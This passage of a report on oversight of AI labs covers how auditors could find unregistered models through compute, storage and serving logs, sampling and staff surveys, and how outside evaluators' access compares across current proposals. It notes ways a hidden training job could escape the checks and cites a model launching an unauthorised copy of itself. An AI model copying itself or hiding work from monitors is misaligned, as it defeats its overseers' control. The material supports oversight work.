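Distillation is only partly easier to detect. Training the small student described earlier took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so two such runs would fit in the gap. Generating the teacher's text took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would stand out unless somebody reused text that a registered project had already generated.

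To find small derivatives, the auditor would do better to track access to weights than compute use. A job that fine-tunes the public assistant has to read the assistant's 1,000 gigabytes of weights, and the storage system can log every read. The auditor could list each job that opened a registered weights file and check whether it saved new weights. Training a student model doesn't require reading its teacher's weights, but the teacher's serving logs would show one internal account requesting trillions of tokens.

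A model can be missing from the registry even when the balance has no gap, if somebody labels its job falsely. A secret post-training job of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about a million chip-hours, and an engineer could file it under "experiments too small for an entry". Auditors of company accounts often sample by value, so a large invoice is more likely to be picked than a small one. Alder's auditor could do the same by picking random chip-hours from the experiments category and examining the job that used each one.

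The secret job would account for about 4% of the 25 million hours in the category, so 100 randomly chosen hours would include part of it about 99% of the time. Splitting it into many short jobs wouldn't lower that figure, though each piece would look less suspicious. The chance of sampling the $560 fine-tune would be less than one in a thousand.

### What outside auditors can see now

An auditor on Alder's staff could run all these checks if the board ordered it. An outside auditor depends on what the company agrees to show or what a law requires. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

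METR was the first to get this access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can't block METR's findings, but it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, including customer data and model architecture details. METR may say what it removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

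Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company can't publish, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. This suggests that METR can see at least some compute figures, but the announcement doesn't promise raw logs or a full list of models. If a lab hid a project from its own risk staff, an evaluator with the same access as those employees wouldn't see it either.

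A completeness check suits a small team because software does the matching. Six people could get through the 50 unmatched files from Alder's storage scan in about four working days, provided they could read the storage system's records. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs has a fair objection to a general review by so few people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

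OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the White House accord.

The accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, commits each of them to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). An auditor could truthfully report that monitoring works on every model in the registry while an unlisted model runs with no monitoring. The commitments are voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A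 Name?* (2026) points out, and the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. If one of those standards required a registry entry for every set of weights a company keeps or runs, the auditor's job would include checking for missing entries.

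*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also proposes three standard levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators can query the model, its checkpoints and its helpful-only versions for at least 20 working days. At the middle level, they can also fine-tune the model. At the highest, they can see its internal workings and the company's full test reports and staff access rules.

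None of the levels in Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy includes a model registry or compute records. The taxonomy starts from a model that the company has already presented for testing, so it suits an accuracy check. Some of the safeguards they recommend would hinder a completeness check. For example, limiting evaluators to the information necessary for their role is sensible for someone testing one model's knowledge of biology, but someone looking for unlisted models needs a shallow view of everything.

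Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss risks that arise earlier, such as a model starting an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company. It says outsiders should examine, for example, whether a company's monitors cover every deployment, which nobody can determine without a complete list of deployments. Apollo Research is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted this argument, but the point is sound.

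The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, contains the strongest proposed right of access. A large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows its own safety framework. The auditor would get timely access to all records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the work. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a government-licensed verifier, which would cover internal use as well and report at least every six months.

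If a developer argued that raw compute logs aren't reasonably necessary for either job, the auditor could fairly reply that the bill requires the framework to apply to each of the developer's frontier models, and nobody can confirm that without knowing what they all are. The auditor would have to describe any material restriction on its access in its report to the government, so a refusal to hand over the scheduler's logs would be on record. A developer that broke the access rule could also face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

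Even so, the right would cover only what an auditor needs for frontier models, so a lab could object to a search for independently trained models as small as Alder Mini.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits from 2028. If those audits test whether a company has followed its own published framework, as the federal bill's annual audits would, what they cover will depend heavily on what the company put in that framework. An auditor would have little to check about a lab's registry if the framework never mentions one.

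| Arrangement | Standing | Right to the full registry? | Right to raw compute records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three access levels | Proposal | No | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary, under way | Not promised by name | Not promised by name, though Anthropic mentions compute information |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Voluntary, first phase | Unclear | Unclear |
| White House accord | Voluntary, auditors due by 31 December 2026 | No | No |
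| FRONTIER Act bill | Not law | If "reasonably necessary" | If "reasonably necessary" |

An auditor's financial ties to a lab also matter, because an auditor who hopes for more work may not insist on logs the lab hasn't offered. Anthropic's other evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such ties. The House bill would let developers pay their auditors but would bar any financial interest between them and any fee that depends on the result.

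Alder could settle most of this in a contract that gives its auditor read access to the scheduler, storage, serving and billing records, lets the auditor choose the dates to examine, and allows the auditor to publish a list of anything Alder withheld. The auditor could report the number of unlisted models and the size of the unexplained gap without revealing how any model works.

### What staff can add

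An auditor could privately ask a random selection of Alder's staff to name every model they used in the past month, then compare their answers with the registry. Staff notice things that no log records, such as a colleague asking for help with an unfamiliar model. A project that only five people know about would probably not come up, but a team fine-tune might.

Staff answers can also help the auditor estimate how many models all the searches have missed. Suppose a storage scan finds 60 models, staff name 50, and 40 are in both lists. If the two searches are independent, the total is about 60 × 50 / 40, or 75. The two lists together contain 70 models, so about five are probably still missing. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if somebody has hidden a model from both searches.

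Some staff will report a missing entry only if they are protected. California's SB 53 gives special whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A storage engineer who found two terabytes of unlabelled weights might not qualify and would have to rely on more general employment law. The House bill would let any member of the public report confidentially to the government, but only about "critical safety incidents" such as stolen weights or loss of control. An unregistered model wouldn't count unless something had already gone wrong. Alder could fill the gap by letting any employee or contractor report a suspected missing entry directly to the auditor, who could check it against the logs without revealing who reported it.
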